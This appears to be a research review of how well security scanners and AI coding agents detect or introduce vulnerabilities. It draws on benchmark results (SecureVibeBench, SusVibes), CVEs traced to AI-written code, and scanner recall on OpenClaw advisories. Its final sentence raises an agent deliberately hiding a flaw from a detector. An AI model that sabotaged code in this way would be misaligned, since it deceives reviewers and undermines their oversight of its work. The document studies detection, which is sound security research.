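Source code scanners helped find 38 of the 75 confirmed flaws, about half. Their recall may be lower, because all three methods may have missed other flaws. One person made all the judgements. Most of the flaws were configuration problems, such as missing security headers. The most serious one let an attacker forge login tokens and take over any account, because the secret used to sign the tokens was in the source code. Only manual testing showed that the attack worked.

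Snyk, which sells a scanner, published a larger comparison. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, tested detectors on 20 open-source web applications with 108 known flaws. Some of the flaws came from deliberately vulnerable demonstration programs, and the researchers planted others with AI help. Snyk's scanner found 89 of the flaws, and Claude Code's built-in security review, running Opus 5, found 85. Together they found 101. The 12 that only Claude Code found included authorization flaws, and seven of them spanned more than one file.

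Snyk's 82% recall is far above what scanners achieved on real flaws in the Java and C studies. The test set probably explains much of the difference. Each flaw in it was required to have a path from outside input to a dangerous operation, which is what taint analysis looks for. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, as they were in NIST's Wireshark test.

The results for Claude Code also depended on its instructions. The built-in review excludes one type of flaw and reports two others only when it is extremely confident. It found 9 of the 20 flaws of these three types. With the researchers' own instructions, the same model found 16.

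### Changes to large codebases

Agents also add features to software that people have developed for years. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents repeat human mistakes in such software. For each of thousands of known vulnerabilities, the researchers tried to find the commit that introduced it. They kept a case only if a program written to exploit the flaw failed on the version before the commit and worked on the version after it. Further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, including curl and Wireshark.

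The projects average about 555,000 lines of code. An agent receives the version from just before the mistake and a description of the change the programmer was making, with no mention of security. The researchers then run the project's own tests and compare the results with those of the programmer's version. They also run the exploit program to see whether the agent has introduced the same flaw, and run Semgrep before and after the agent's change to look for new alarms.

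The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code in 46.7% of tasks. 23.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the two security checks, so about half of its working solutions failed at least one check.

The exploit programs caught most of these failures. Averaged over the five models tested, about 25% of SWE-agent's solutions and 24% of those from another agent, OpenHands, worked but failed a security check. Solutions that failed only the Semgrep check made up 4.9% of the total across three agents. The results don't give Semgrep's recall, because a solution that failed the exploit test counted as vulnerable whether or not Semgrep had also flagged it.

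Semgrep can catch new flaws that the exploit program wasn't written for, but many of its alarms were false. Chen and colleagues read 120 of the flagged solutions and judged about 11% vulnerable, 39% risky under certain conditions and 50% sound. When they ignored alarms that Semgrep also raised on the human programmer's version, the 4.9% fell to 2.6%.

A human had introduced a vulnerability in every one of these tasks, so the scores don't measure how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work, or whether they do so more often than people. All the original flaws are memory errors, so the exploit programs don't test for missing permission checks.

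SusVibes, one of the benchmarks in Kabanov's study of four models, covers a wider range of flaws. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its 186 tasks from Python projects in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. They removed the affected feature, asked an agent to write it again, and judged the result with tests based on the developers' own. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about 79% of the working solutions were vulnerable. Like SecureVibeBench, the study selected tasks that people had got wrong, and its models are now old.

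### CVEs traced to AI-written code

Public vulnerability records show which flaws in AI-written code have reached released software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for CVEs and other security advisories for flaws introduced by AI-generated code. For the period from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

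Several of the listed flaws depend on what the application was meant to allow. OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer, had a list of people allowed to send it commands through a chat service. It accepted a match on a sender's display name, which anyone can change, instead of requiring a fixed ID. In another chat connection, an empty list of permitted users allowed everyone.

The 78 cases are less than 0.2% of the advisories, but that isn't the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, which researchers normally need to trace a flaw back to the change that introduced it. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, called the count a lower bound. He said OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but most traces of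 AI were gone and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) adds that authorship records in Git, the system that stores commits, are self-declared, and that an AI tool's name can be confused with a person's.

Some researchers instead use a classifier to recognise AI-written code, which doesn't require a signature. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) applied one to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Any mistakes the classifier makes carry over into the counts.

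A rising count may also just mean that agents are writing more code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files in which a human had fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous change. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. This is some evidence against the idea that agents introduce more bugs than people do. But the previous change may not have caused the bug, and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

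Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, ran scanners on code from 217 OpenClaw advisories. With their existing rules, Semgrep's commercial version found 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL found 13.8%. The researchers then wrote new rules based on 229 earlier OpenClaw advisories, including rules for missing permission checks. Recall rose to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL. So a scanner can look for missing checks once someone has worked out where a project needs them. The new rules also raised many false alarms on OpenClaw's current code, so people would have to sort through the results.

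As a rough illustration, suppose Semgrep had the same 21.7% recall on the vulnerable solutions in SusVibes and raised no false alarms. A working solution that passed the scan would still have a 75% chance of being vulnerable, compared with 79% before the scan.

The flaws in these applications, benchmarks and CVEs appear to be mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would do on code from an agent trying to hide a flaw.
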